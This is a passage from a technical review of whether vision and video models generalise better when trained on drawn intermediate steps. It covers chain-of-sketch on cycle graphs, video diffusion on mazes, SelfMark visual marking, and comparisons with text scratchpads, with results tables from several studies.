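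Some of the inductive model's remaining errors may come from misreading the image rather than from faulty reasoning. In the cycle images, more nodes share the same space, so they are closer together and their links cross more often. The model also has to follow a longer path. Rectangular mazes keep the same layout, which may help explain why the model solved almost all of them.

#### Finding the cause

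Inductive CoS differs from single-frame CoS in several ways, so Lotfi and colleagues removed parts of the method on the cycle task. They again trained on 12-node graphs and averaged accuracy over the larger graphs.

| Method | Familiar size | Larger graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive CoS | 100% | 88.2% |
| Trained only on correct frames | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| Fixed number of passes, no stopping signal | 99.9% | 80.9% |
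| Multi-frame CoS | 100% | 64.8% |
| Single-frame CoS | 100% | 64.8% |

Training the network on its own frames added 3 percentage points, and the stopping signal added about 7. Without the signal, the network ran for a large fixed number of passes and had to learn to leave a finished sketch unchanged.

The most important comparison is between inductive and multi-frame CoS, which learn from the same intermediate frames. The multi-frame model did no better on larger graphs than the model that saw only the finished sketch. The frames helped with larger graphs only when the network used one frame to produce the next.

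Parallel drawing should fail here because longer cycles need more steps. A single cycle of 12 nodes takes about 7 frames to colour, and one of 24 nodes takes about 13. The multi-frame model has a fixed set of output layers, so it has none for the additional frames. It also has only one pass to trace the whole cycle, whatever its length. The inductive model can repeat the same step more times for a longer cycle.

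The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of hiding older frames, because the inductive model also reuses its weights and does more computation on larger problems. A useful control would be a model that draws frames in order but can see all the earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues' comparison of text scratchpads comes closer to that control.

The inductive model's advantage on larger graphs seemed smaller with 632 million weights than with 86 million. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that the large inductive model may have memorised more of its training data, because it processes two steps for each example.

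### How one finished sketch can teach many steps

A single finished sketch helps, which may seem odd because colouring a whole cycle correctly requires tracing it, and the model could not learn to trace cycles from labels.

Lotfi and colleagues looked at the sketches that a single-frame model produced during training on the cycle task. At first it coloured only the rightmost node. Later it added that node's two neighbours, then the next two, and so on around the cycle. In mazes, the coloured area spread outwards from the start. The model learned the parts in this order even though the training data contained only finished sketches.

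They call this the *staircase effect*, after earlier theoretical work on parity. With bits written as +1 and −1, the parity of k bits is the product x₁x₂…x_k, which is hard to learn directly when k is large. But the following sum is easy to learn, even though its last term is the same product:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_k.

The network can first detect x₁ alone. It then needs to find only one more bit to learn x₁x₂, and one more for the next term. The time needed to learn the sum therefore grows roughly in proportion to the total number of bits.

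A finished sketch has the same structure. The colour of the rightmost node depends on only a small part of the image. Once the network has learned to colour all the nodes within two links of it, it needs to follow only one more link to colour those three links away. Learning each part of the sketch makes the next part easier to learn, whereas the label has no easy part to learn first.

This may also explain why the skill doesn't extend beyond the training size. A model trained on 12 nodes has learned to colour nodes up to six links away, but its training never taught it to colour a node seven links away. The inductive model learns to extend whatever region is already coloured, rather than learning a separate stage for each distance.

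### What the study leaves open

The models without sketches never learned the training problems, so the tests on harder problems only compare one kind of step supervision with another. They do not show how a model that had learned mazes from labels alone would handle longer distances. The recurrent maze networks discussed earlier learned to solve larger mazes without intermediate frames, although their target images marked the whole route. The failure of a standard vision Transformer without sketches therefore does not show that every network needs them.

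The images are also artificial, and a known algorithm generates every frame. Its designer decides where the drawing starts, how much each frame adds and when to stop. Nobody has such a procedure for most real images. Lotfi and colleagues also rely on having one correct next frame. If several drawings were equally good, a model trained to match pixels might produce a blurred average of them, so the method would need some way to choose one.

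They acknowledge that suitable training data are scarce and propose videos of people solving geometry problems or other visual tasks as one source. They also suggest that multimodal models, which handle both text and images, might learn to draw useful sketches from examples in the prompt or through reinforcement learning.

### Newer models on mazes and tangled lines

In 2025, Lotfi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini on 1,000 images of each type without letting them run code. On cycles with 6 nodes, the models scored between 62 and 69 percent when given detailed instructions. With 10 nodes, and on 6 × 6 mazes, all three scored close to 50 percent. Adding four example images to the prompt made little difference.

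Models from 2026 are much better at some mazes, so the near-chance scores from 2025 are no longer a good guide to what multimodal models can do with mazes. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) asked models to find the shortest path through mazes made of square tiles, or to report that none exists. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes when it could reason before answering and 15 when it could not.

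These models do not draw their steps, though. In their visible reasoning, the Claude models copy the maze into a text grid and then search it step by step. Rodríguez Salgado argues that the other models do the same, although the evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes from images and 90 when given the correct text grid, so its main difficulty was reading the picture. GPT-5.5 solved four of ten larger mazes (20 × 20 tiles), and three of those four had no path to find.

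The strings task is a harder test for this approach than a tile maze because a tangle of curves is harder to turn into text. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) found that most models at the time could not trace lines. According to *TraversalBench* (2026), many models follow long stretches of a path correctly and then fail where it crosses itself. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) notes that people also trace curves bit by bit, and find it harder when the path is long or cluttered.

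Mazes that change as the model acts pose other difficulties. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), two newer models solved 18 of 100 such mazes and none of those with a switch. The main obstacle was discovering what the objects do, which models do not learn by following a path.

#### Marks that a pretrained model can read

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether drawing helps a pretrained multimodal model. Their method, SelfMark, has three stages:

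1. The model predicts where marks should go on the image, such as along a safe route or over one curve in a tangle.
2. A small network turns these predictions into vectors like those that the model's vision system would produce for a real drawing.
3. The model reads these vectors along with the original image and answers.

Here the model places all the marks at once, so the result is closer to a single finished sketch than to a series of frames. Unlike in single-frame CoS, the model reads the marks before answering. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on planning a route around holes in a grid and on finding where a curve ends. Guessing scores about 15 percent on the curve task.

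| Training and marks | Route planning | Tangled curves |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| SelfMark | 92.9% | 50.3% |
| SelfMark, marks removed at test time | 76.8% | 13.0% |
| SelfMark, marks mirrored at test time | 76.3% | 17.4% |
| SelfMark, correct marks supplied | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Trained to locate the marks, but given none to read | 72.6% | 46.0% |

Removing or misplacing the model's marks made its answers less accurate, so it was clearly using them. When the marks were correct, its answers were almost always right, so most of its errors came from misplaced marks.

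The last row separates the effect of training on the targets from the effect of reading the drawing. On tangled curves, learning where the marks belong provided most of the gain, even without marks to read. This resembles the earlier result on parity. For route planning, the targets alone did not help, and the model needed to read the marks.

SelfMark also lists the squares of its route in text before giving the moves, while the answer-only model gives the moves directly. The written steps could therefore explain some of the gain in route planning, but probably not most of it, because accuracy fell below the answer-only model's when Liu and colleagues removed the marks.

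They also tried training the marks using only the final answer, without showing the model correct drawings. Accuracy on the curves fell to 15 percent, and supplying the correct locations made no difference. The model had learned to ignore the marks, much as the language models discussed earlier gained nothing from hidden steps trained only on answers.

A stronger starting model reduced the need for marks. Qwen3.5-9B reached 71.8 percent on the curves after training on answers alone and 82.2 percent with SelfMark. The same generator produced the training and test images, each with three to five curves, so the experiment does not test whether marks would help with more densely tangled curves than those in training.

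## Do video generators reason frame by frame on harder puzzles?

Most video generators refine all the frames of a clip together instead of working out later frames from earlier ones. On mazes, they settle most of the route early in that process. Training on small mazes can prepare them for larger ones, but they often fail when the path gets longer. Long problems become much easier when the generator finishes one short clip before it starts the next.

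A video's frames seem like reasoning steps because a video of a ball rolling through a maze, for example, shows every intermediate position. Some researchers call this chain-of-frames reasoning, and *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) describes it as using the frames as a visual scratchpad.

### How a diffusion model makes a clip

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the version used in these studies, training mixes a clean clip x₀ with random noise ε:

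x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε.

At t = 0 the clip is clean, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives a mixture of the two and learns to predict v = ε − x₀, the difference between the noise and the clip. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and typically takes 40 or 50 small steps towards a clean clip, predicting v at each step to work out the next move. A picture of the puzzle and a written instruction guide every step.

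Each refinement step changes the whole clip, and attention passes information between frames in both directions, so a late frame can influence an early one. By contrast, a model that uses a written scratchpad or inductive chain-of-sketch completes each step before starting the next.

Researchers can also inspect the unfinished clip. At any stage, x_t − t·v gives the model's current estimate of the final video.

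### Larger mazes and longer paths

In *Thinking in Frames*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a video generator with 5 billion weights, on 4,000 animated mazes. The mazes ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 cells, and the paths had 2 to 12 steps. The moving character was one of 40 icons. The table shows how often the character followed the correct path exactly.

| Test mazes | Steps in path | Familiar icons | New icons |
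|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 | 2 to 12 | 96% | 95.5% |
| 7 × 7 | 2 to 12 | 90% | 92% |
| 8 × 8 | 2 to 12 | 80% | 78% |
| 5 × 5 | 13 to 18 | 44% | 36% |
| 6 × 6 | 13 to 18 | 42% | 42% |
| 7 × 7 | 13 to 18 | 40% | 38% |
| 8 × 8 | 13 to 18 | 32% | 32% |

Longer paths reduced accuracy much more than larger grids did. On 8 × 8 mazes, accuracy fell from 80 to 32 percent when the paths were longer than those in training.

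Accuracy on larger mazes and longer paths rose as Li and colleagues lengthened the generated clips from 61 to 121 frames, though on long paths it fell again at 141. They compare this to letting a language model reason for longer. A simpler explanation is that the longer clips gave each step about as many frames as it had in training. If the animations fill the clip, a 12-step path in an 81-frame training video gets about 7 frames per step. An 18-step path gets only 4.5 in a clip of that length, but about 7 in a 121-frame clip. When Li and colleagues varied the number of frames per step directly, 7 or more worked better than 5, which fits this explanation.

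Li and colleagues also tested the model on irregular mazes with diagonal passages, although the training mazes had only horizontal and vertical ones. The model sometimes solved these mazes, but the researchers say it succeeded less often than on ordinary ones, and they give examples rather than a success rate.

### When the final picture is enough

Li and colleagues compared the video model with an image editor on tangrams, a puzzle in which seven flat pieces must fill a silhouette. The video model animated the pieces going into place one by one. The editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, learned to turn the starting picture directly into the finished one. These are the percentages of new silhouettes that each model filled correctly with all seven pieces:

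| Starting picture | Image editor | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette only | 32.0% | 0.8% |
| Silhouette, with the pieces beside it at random angles | 43.2% | 22.4% |
| Silhouette, with the pieces beside it at the right angles | 76.0% | 60.8% |

The image editor outperformed the video model on all three versions. It has 20 billion weights, four times as many as the video model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frames. The video model also has to preserve the shape of every piece throughout the clip, and its success correlated with how well it did this. Adding frames didn't significantly improve its results.

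The animation's frames may also be poor intermediate steps, because the model must already know how the other pieces will fit before it can place the first one correctly. Like the forward path in the star-graph task, the frames show a solution without breaking the search for it into easier parts.

Video models did better in a broader comparison. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained nine generators on 250 kinds of visual puzzle and tested them on 50 others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best video model scored 0.53 on the new puzzles, the best model that alternates text and images scored 0.46, and the best single-image model scored 0.33. However, Seedream-5.0-Pro, a commercial image model without this training, scored 0.63. The quality of the underlying model may therefore matter at least as much as whether it produces a video.

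### Reaching the goal by the wrong route

In *Reasoning via Video*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of transfer with VR-Bench, a collection of 7,920 puzzle videos covering regular mazes, mazes with curved paths, 3D mazes, fields of traps and Sokoban puzzles. They fine-tuned the same 5-billion-weight generator on easy puzzles of each type, then tested it on harder ones with larger grids, more branches or more obstacles.

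| Puzzle | Exact shortest path: easy / medium / hard | Reached the goal: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 0% / 4% / 0% | 83% / 42% / 58% |
| Curved maze | 83% / 67% / 54% | 96% / 88% / 63% |
| 3D maze | 42% / 0% / 4% | 100% / 79% / 83% |
| Trap field | 63% / 0% / 13% | 100% / 96% / 63% |
| Sokoban | 4% / 0% / 0% | 83% / 46% / 33% |

The second measure checks only whether the moving object ends in the goal area, so it can count a ball that passed through a wall as a success. Newman and colleagues consider the first measure too strict because a maze can have several valid routes and small tracking errors can spoil a match. The true success rate probably lies between the two. By either measure, the model generalised well to harder curved mazes, but the evidence for the other puzzles is much weaker. Judging by the percentages, each difficulty level seems to have had only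 24 test puzzles.

The gap between the measures was even larger on new types of puzzle. A model trained on trap fields reached the goal in 93 percent of regular mazes but never followed the shortest path. On average, it completed 11 percent of that path before its first wrong step. Across all transfers to a new type, models produced the exact path in 0 to 5.6 percent of cases.

A new visual style also lowered accuracy. Wan and colleagues trained on one style per puzzle and tested on two others. The rate of exact paths fell from 65 percent to 43 and 50 percent on 3D mazes, and from 39 percent to 10 and 0 percent on trap fields. Li and colleagues found that new icons made little difference, but they had trained on 40 icons and changed only the moving character, while Wan and colleagues changed the look of the whole maze.

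### The route appears early

Newman and colleagues looked at how a route forms during refinement, using two generators that they did not train on mazes. In their main test, an elf has to reach a gift without falling into a frozen lake.

The researchers mapped how much movement each video had in each cell of the grid. They then compared the map from an unfinished estimate with the map from the final video, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. On 4 × 4 mazes, the larger generator, Wan2.2-14B, averaged 0.93 after 5 of its 40 refinement steps, compared with about 0.32 between videos that started from different random noise. The map shows where the elf goes but not in what order, so it can't show whether the timing is also fixed by then.

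Newman and colleagues also added noise back to unfinished videos and let the model complete them again. The new routes were usually close to the old ones, which suggests that the initial noise largely determines the route.

This makes it possible to discard bad attempts early. With the computation needed for ten full videos, the method can screen 73 rough drafts and finish only the most promising. A separate program scores the drafts using the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes.

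Even with screening, the generator rarely solved long mazes. It was reliable on paths of up to 9 steps, but its success rate fell below 10 percent on paths of 13 or more. The number of lakes had almost no effect on success. Newman and colleagues suggest that the clip is too short for the elf to complete a longer route, which is consistent with *Thinking in Frames*, where extra frames helped.

The researchers therefore joined clips, using the last frame of one as the first frame of the next. On paths of 10 to 13 steps, full videos without screening succeeded 7 percent of the time, screening raised this to 16 percent, and screening with up to three joined clips raised it to 67 percent. On longer paths, joining clips raised the success rate only from 2 to 15 percent. The joined clips used up to three times as much computation as screening alone. The scoring program also chose where to continue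 and rejected illegal moves, so the 67 percent measures the generator and the program working together.

Some failures suggest that the model generates the ending without first finding a path to it. On hard mazes, it sometimes moved the gift next to the elf or created a second elf near the gift. The video ended with an elf at the gift, although no elf had travelled the full path.

### Does one frame determine the next?

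Newman and colleagues found that most of the route was in place after a few refinement steps. This suggests that the model doesn't compute each frame from the one before. If it did, it would have to settle the start of the route before the end. The model may still do some step-by-step work, because information can pass between frames at every refinement step. But the number of these steps is fixed in advance, however long the problem is.

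Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Demystifying Video Reasoning* that reasoning happens across refinement steps. They inspected unfinished estimates for 200 examples and found that 72 percent of the examples showed several candidate solutions at once. In one maze, a robot appeared to take both the upper and lower routes until the upper one faded.

They then disrupted the process in two ways. Replacing every frame with noise at a single refinement step lowered the average score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every refinement step did much less damage. The disruptions are unequal because the first destroys the whole unfinished clip and the second only a small part of it. Still, if each frame depended on the one before, the ruined frame should have spoiled every frame after it. The model could apparently fill the gap using frames on both sides.

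Intermediate images matter more when a model produces them in sequence. Xu and colleagues tested this with a trained model that alternates text and images:

| Change to the intermediate steps | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| Text removed | 0.533 |
| Images replaced with noise | 0.190 |
| Images removed | 0.099 |

The answers clearly depended on the images. However, a version trained from the start to draw a single image scored 0.527, so the puzzles did not require so many. Much of the collapse probably came from removing images the model had learned to rely on.

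A correct answer is also poor evidence that the frames before it were right. The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* cites a benchmark on which answers can improve while intermediate frames remain inconsistent.

### Finishing one step before starting the next

In *Memento*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether drawn steps help when the model refines all the steps together. One of their six tasks is to add a row of numbers, such as 9 + 5 + 6 + 8 + 3. In some versions, the training video shows the remaining sum after each addition: 14 + 6 + 8 + 3, then 20 + 8 + 3, and so on. Other tasks involve tracking a rolling die or the path of a bouncing ball.

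They varied whether the video showed this state and whether the model made one long clip or a chain of short ones. In a chain, each clip covers one step and starts from the last frame of the previous clip, with no access to older frames. All four versions used the same training problems and the same total number of frames. These are the success rates on four-step problems:

| Task | One clip | One clip, state drawn | Chain, no state drawn | Chain, state drawn |
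|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7% | 4% | 0% | 93% |
| Multiplication | 13% | 12% | 14% | 73% |
| Rolling die | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Maze with stops in a set order | 37% | 60% | 46% | 89% |
| Ball bouncing under gravity | 29% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Ball in a polygonal box | 7% | 9% | 1% | 29% |
| Average | 16% | 18% | 12% | 66% |

Drawing the running sum inside one clip did not help with addition, although a language model can use the same information in a written scratchpad. The frame showing the sum was still changing while the model formed the frames that depended on it. A chain of clips without the drawn sum also failed, because each new clip started from a finished frame that did not contain the sum.

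When Tian and colleagues increased the number of refinement steps from 50 to 200, the average score for one plain clip stayed at 16 percent. Clips also could not reliably handle two steps of a problem each. On eight-step addition, a chain of eight clips solved 93 percent of problems, but a chain of four solved only 16 percent.

The chains did worst with moving balls, where small errors in position and speed carry over to the next clip. With eight steps, success in the polygonal box fell to 8 percent. Tian and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and number of steps, so they did not test whether a model trained on four steps could continue to eight.

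In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also had a model generate its video in order, but gave it access to all the earlier segments. The model learned to draw a special frame when it had finished. They counted a solution as correct only if it reached the goal and every move followed the rules. Across puzzles and robot planning tasks, their method raised the average success rate by 48 percentage points over refining all the frames together. Some of that gain may come from letting the model decide when to stop.

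Devoting more of the training to very noisy segments added 37 points over ordinary training. With little noise, the next state is already visible, so the model can sharpen the picture without learning which move is legal. Heavy noise hides the next state, so the model has to infer it. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting system also solves larger puzzles and handles layouts outside its training range.

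## How do the results for text and for images compare?

Training on steps has similar effects in text and in images. It makes hard tasks learnable, and the steps carry over to longer problems most reliably when the model finishes one state and computes the next from it. It is still unclear whether models generalise better with text or with images. *Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the most direct comparison, gave the same puzzles to models that wrote their answers and models that drew their steps, but tested only the drawing models on puzzles larger than those in training.

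### The cycle task as text and as a drawing

The text and image studies overlap most on the cycle task. Abbe and colleagues gave it to language models as a list of links, and Lotfi and colleagues gave it to vision models as a drawing.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 24 nodes, paths of 6 steps | 12 nodes |
| Harder test problems | 24 nodes, paths of 12 steps | 14 to 24 nodes |
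| Result with the whole solution | Failed, with the full path kept in view | 64.8%, with a finished sketch or all frames drawn in parallel |
| Result with the latest state only | Generalised to the longer paths | 88.2% |

All of these models had learned their training problems. At their hardest, both tests roughly double the number of steps. In the image test, colouring a single cycle takes about 7 frames with 12 nodes and 13 with 24. Neither test adds new input positions, because the text version keeps the same number of links and the vision model cuts every image into 196 patches. Guessing the final label would score 50 percent in both tests.

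The results still can't show whether text or images did better. The language models in the cycle experiments had 10 to 85 million weights, and the vision models had 22 to 632 million. The 88.2 percent is an average over several graph sizes, whereas the text test used a single path length. The text test also added steps without changing the graph's size. The larger drawings were more crowded, so some of the vision model's errors may come from misreading the links.

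The language model failed because it had overfitted to six-step paths, whereas the vision models that drew everything in one pass failed because they had no way to take more steps.

Hiding the older states solved the problem in text, but in images, drawing the frames in order may have mattered more. Zhang and colleagues report that their video method, ViDecide, still solved larger puzzles when it kept all its earlier segments visible. The evidence that a model should use only the latest state is therefore stronger for text than for images.

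The drawn version also seems harder to learn without steps. The smallest language model learned the 12-node task from answers alone, but a vision model trained from random weights did not. The vision model has to find the links in the picture before it can follow them. However, the language model kept receiving new examples, up to about 51 million, while the vision model had one million images.

### What a state contains

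An inductive scratchpad needs the question as well as the latest state. With drawn steps, the latest frame is enough because it contains the problem. In the cycle task, the frame shows all the links, with some of them coloured. The written state is only the name of the current node, which is useless without the list of links.

People who design written steps have to decide what each step should include. A picture shows the whole problem by default, but it also has to show what has changed, such as the running sum in Tian and colleagues' video clips.

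Redrawing the whole scene uses many tokens. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, each picture takes 256 tokens, and the drawing models used about 1,080 tokens per puzzle on average, compared with 12 for models that wrote only a list of moves. But written reasoning can use as many tokens as drawing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model that reasons at length in text, used about 1,180.

Redrawing can also damage the problem itself. If a wall disappears from one frame, a model that uses only the latest frame has no other record of the wall. A language model with an inductive scratchpad and the recurrent maze networks of Bansal and colleagues can always refer back to the original problem.

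#### Small errors in drawings

Written tokens round away small errors, but Lotfi and colleagues' models predict pixel values, so their errors carry over from frame to frame. The model used by Xu and colleagues, however, builds each picture from a fixed set of visual tokens, which also rounds away small errors. To measure the remaining drift, they replaced the model's pictures with correct ones at every step. Accuracy on one type of puzzle rose only from 91.6 to 92.1 percent. The model's pictures had visible flaws, but correct pictures showed similar flaws after being converted to tokens and back.

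Solutions to that puzzle averaged only about three pictures, so the test doesn't show what would happen over dozens of steps. Examples in *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) also suggest that rough pictures can be good enough. In that paper, a multimodal model sketches while planning routes through mazes. The sketches lose some detail in their lines and colours but keep the structure the model needs.

Discrete pictures can still contain serious mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that a character sometimes vanished, jumped across the grid or passed through a wall. For the drawing model trained on demonstrations, 61 to 78 percent of failed attempts included at least one illegal move, depending on the puzzle.

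#### One pass or many

A language model has to write its steps one token at a time, whereas a vision model can produce a finished sketch in a single pass. Lotfi and colleagues found that adding this sketch to the training targets had almost no effect on training time. However, a single pass does not let the model do more work on larger problems.

Drawing the frames in order does allow this, but running time grows with the number of frames, and training on the model's own frames roughly doubled the training time. Predicting all the frames in parallel slowed training even more. On one maze task, training took about 20 times as long, partly because the computer had to load every frame for every example.

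### The same puzzles in text and in pictures

Xu and colleagues used three puzzles. In the first, FrozenLake, an elf has to reach a gift without stepping into a hole in the ice. The second is an ordinary maze. In the third, MiniBehavior, an agent has to pick up a printer and put it on a table. The FrozenLake and maze grids ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 cells, and the MiniBehavior grids were 7 × 7 or 8 × 8.

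The text models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text. They took the starting picture as input and wrote a list of moves. The drawing models were versions of LVM-7B, which was trained only on images and video. They drew the scene after each move. Both kinds of model have about 7 billion weights. The table shows how often each model found a shortest route without a mistake.

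| Puzzle | Written moves, demonstrations | Drawn steps, demonstrations | Drawn steps, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 68.6% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Maze | 60.9% | 59.0% | 74.5% |
| MiniBehavior | 31.3% | 33.8% | 75.8% |
| Average | 53.6% | 56.1% | 80.6% |

After training on demonstrations, the text and image models performed almost the same. On a more lenient measure, the share of the route completed before the first mistake, the text model scored 70 percent and the image model 65 percent.

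Most of the drawing model's advantage came from reinforcement learning. The model first practised drawing random legal moves. A program then gave each new picture 1 point for a move towards the goal, 0 for a legal move that made no progress, and −5 for an illegal one. This is a form of step grading because the reward depends on each move, not only on the final result.

Reinforcement learning did not help the text model, which scored 54 or 60 percent on FrozenLake, depending on the reward, compared with 69 percent after training on demonstrations. Xu and colleagues attribute this to errors in turning the picture into words. That may be part of the reason, but the text and drawing models were also trained differently. Only the drawing model practised on random moves first, and it received a score for each picture, while the text model received one score for its whole list of moves.

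The demonstrations were not equivalent either. In one small puzzle, the elf starts in the bottom right corner (row 3, column 3) and the gift is in the centre.

| Format | What the model produces |
|---|---|
| Written moves | left, up |
| Drawn steps | A picture of the elf at (3, 2), then one of the elf at (2, 2) |
| A matching written scratchpad | left, (3, 2), up, (2, 2) |

The text models trained on demonstrations never wrote anything like the last row. Some described the grid before listing the moves, which raised their FrozenLake score to 73 or 74 percent, but they did not update the elf's position after each move. The experiment therefore comes closer to comparing answer-only training in text with step supervision in images. Given that difference, the drawn demonstrations helped surprisingly little.

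#### Larger grids

Xu and colleagues also tested the drawing models on larger grids than those in training. These are the results for FrozenLake:

| Model | 3 × 3 | 6 × 6 | 7 × 7 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written moves | 97.6% | 34.4% | Not tested |
| Written layout as coordinates, then moves | 93.2% | 41.6% | Not tested |
| Drawn steps, demonstrations | 92.0% | 58.0% | 9.6% |
| Drawn steps, reinforcement learning | 97.6% | 82.4% | 20.4% |

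Within the training range, the drawing models lost less accuracy than the text models as the grids grew, but they failed on most puzzles one size beyond that range. They solved about 10 percent of 7 × 7 mazes, with or without reinforcement learning, and almost none of the 9 × 9 MiniBehavior grids.

This is much worse than Lotfi and colleagues' results with inductive sketches, even though both methods draw one picture at a time. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues' planner can use all its earlier pictures instead of only the latest. But a larger grid also means smaller cells and often a longer route, and the experiment did not vary these separately. Li and colleagues' video generator solved 90 percent of 7 × 7 mazes when the paths were no longer than those in training, so a larger grid alone need not cause such a steep fall.

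### Sketches made with tools

Some systems add drawings to a model's reasoning without training it on worked steps. *Thinking with Patterns* (2026) describes several ways models use pictures while reasoning, including cropping part of an image, drawing on a visual scratchpad and generating pictures of future states.

Visual Sketchpad, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a multimodal model tools for drawing pictures that help it answer questions. As Lotfi and colleagues describe it, the model can draw lines, put boxes around objects with an object detector, or plot a graph with Python code.

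These tools may improve answers, but results obtained with them don't show whether training on drawn steps helps a model generalise. The line-drawing program and the object detector already work, so the model only has to choose what to draw and interpret the result. A model trained on chain-of-sketch has to learn to produce each new picture itself. Lotfi and colleagues add that the questions given to Visual Sketchpad did not require many steps of reasoning. A fair comparison would give both systems the same mazes, with longer paths in the test than in training.

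### Errors in reading the picture

A language model receives the links of a graph as exact symbols, whereas a vision model can misread the image before it starts to reason. Xu and colleagues found that one text model made mistakes in 26 percent of the layouts it described as coordinates and failed on 26 percent of the puzzles. Misreading could therefore explain many of its failures, although the puzzles it misread were not necessarily the ones it failed. In one example, another text model mistook a free cell for a hole and still gave the right route.

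More reasoning in text may do little to correct such mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar ones. Its main measure is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The table shows how Gemini 4 Carbon's score changed when it reasoned for longer.

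| Type of question | Low effort | High effort | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1% | 97.5% | 42.4 |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.1 |

Across the whole exam, the model's reasoning grew from an average of 29 tokens per question to 6,616. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the 18 models' wrong answers to errors of visual perception, although only 58 percent of the questions included an image. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects.

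The gain on vision questions is small partly because tasks such as naming a colour or counting mugs take few steps, so extra reasoning helps less than it would in a long calculation. The exam also varies how long a trained model reasons, not whether its training included steps, and the models answered in text without drawing anything.

Other recent tests also find many perception errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to missing things the picture only implied, and 5 percent to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models on average answered only 16 percent of counting questions correctly, even with three attempts at each.

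But current models read some kinds of pictures well. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of spatial question about real images. It got 94 percent right on questions about which objects were closer or further left, compared with 87 percent for people, although the model and the people answered different sets of questions. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90 percent on vision by the same strict measure. How much perception limits performance therefore depends on both the model and the kind of picture.

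Training on drawn steps might reduce some of these errors by teaching a model where to look, as it seems to have done in Liu and colleagues' test with tangled curves.
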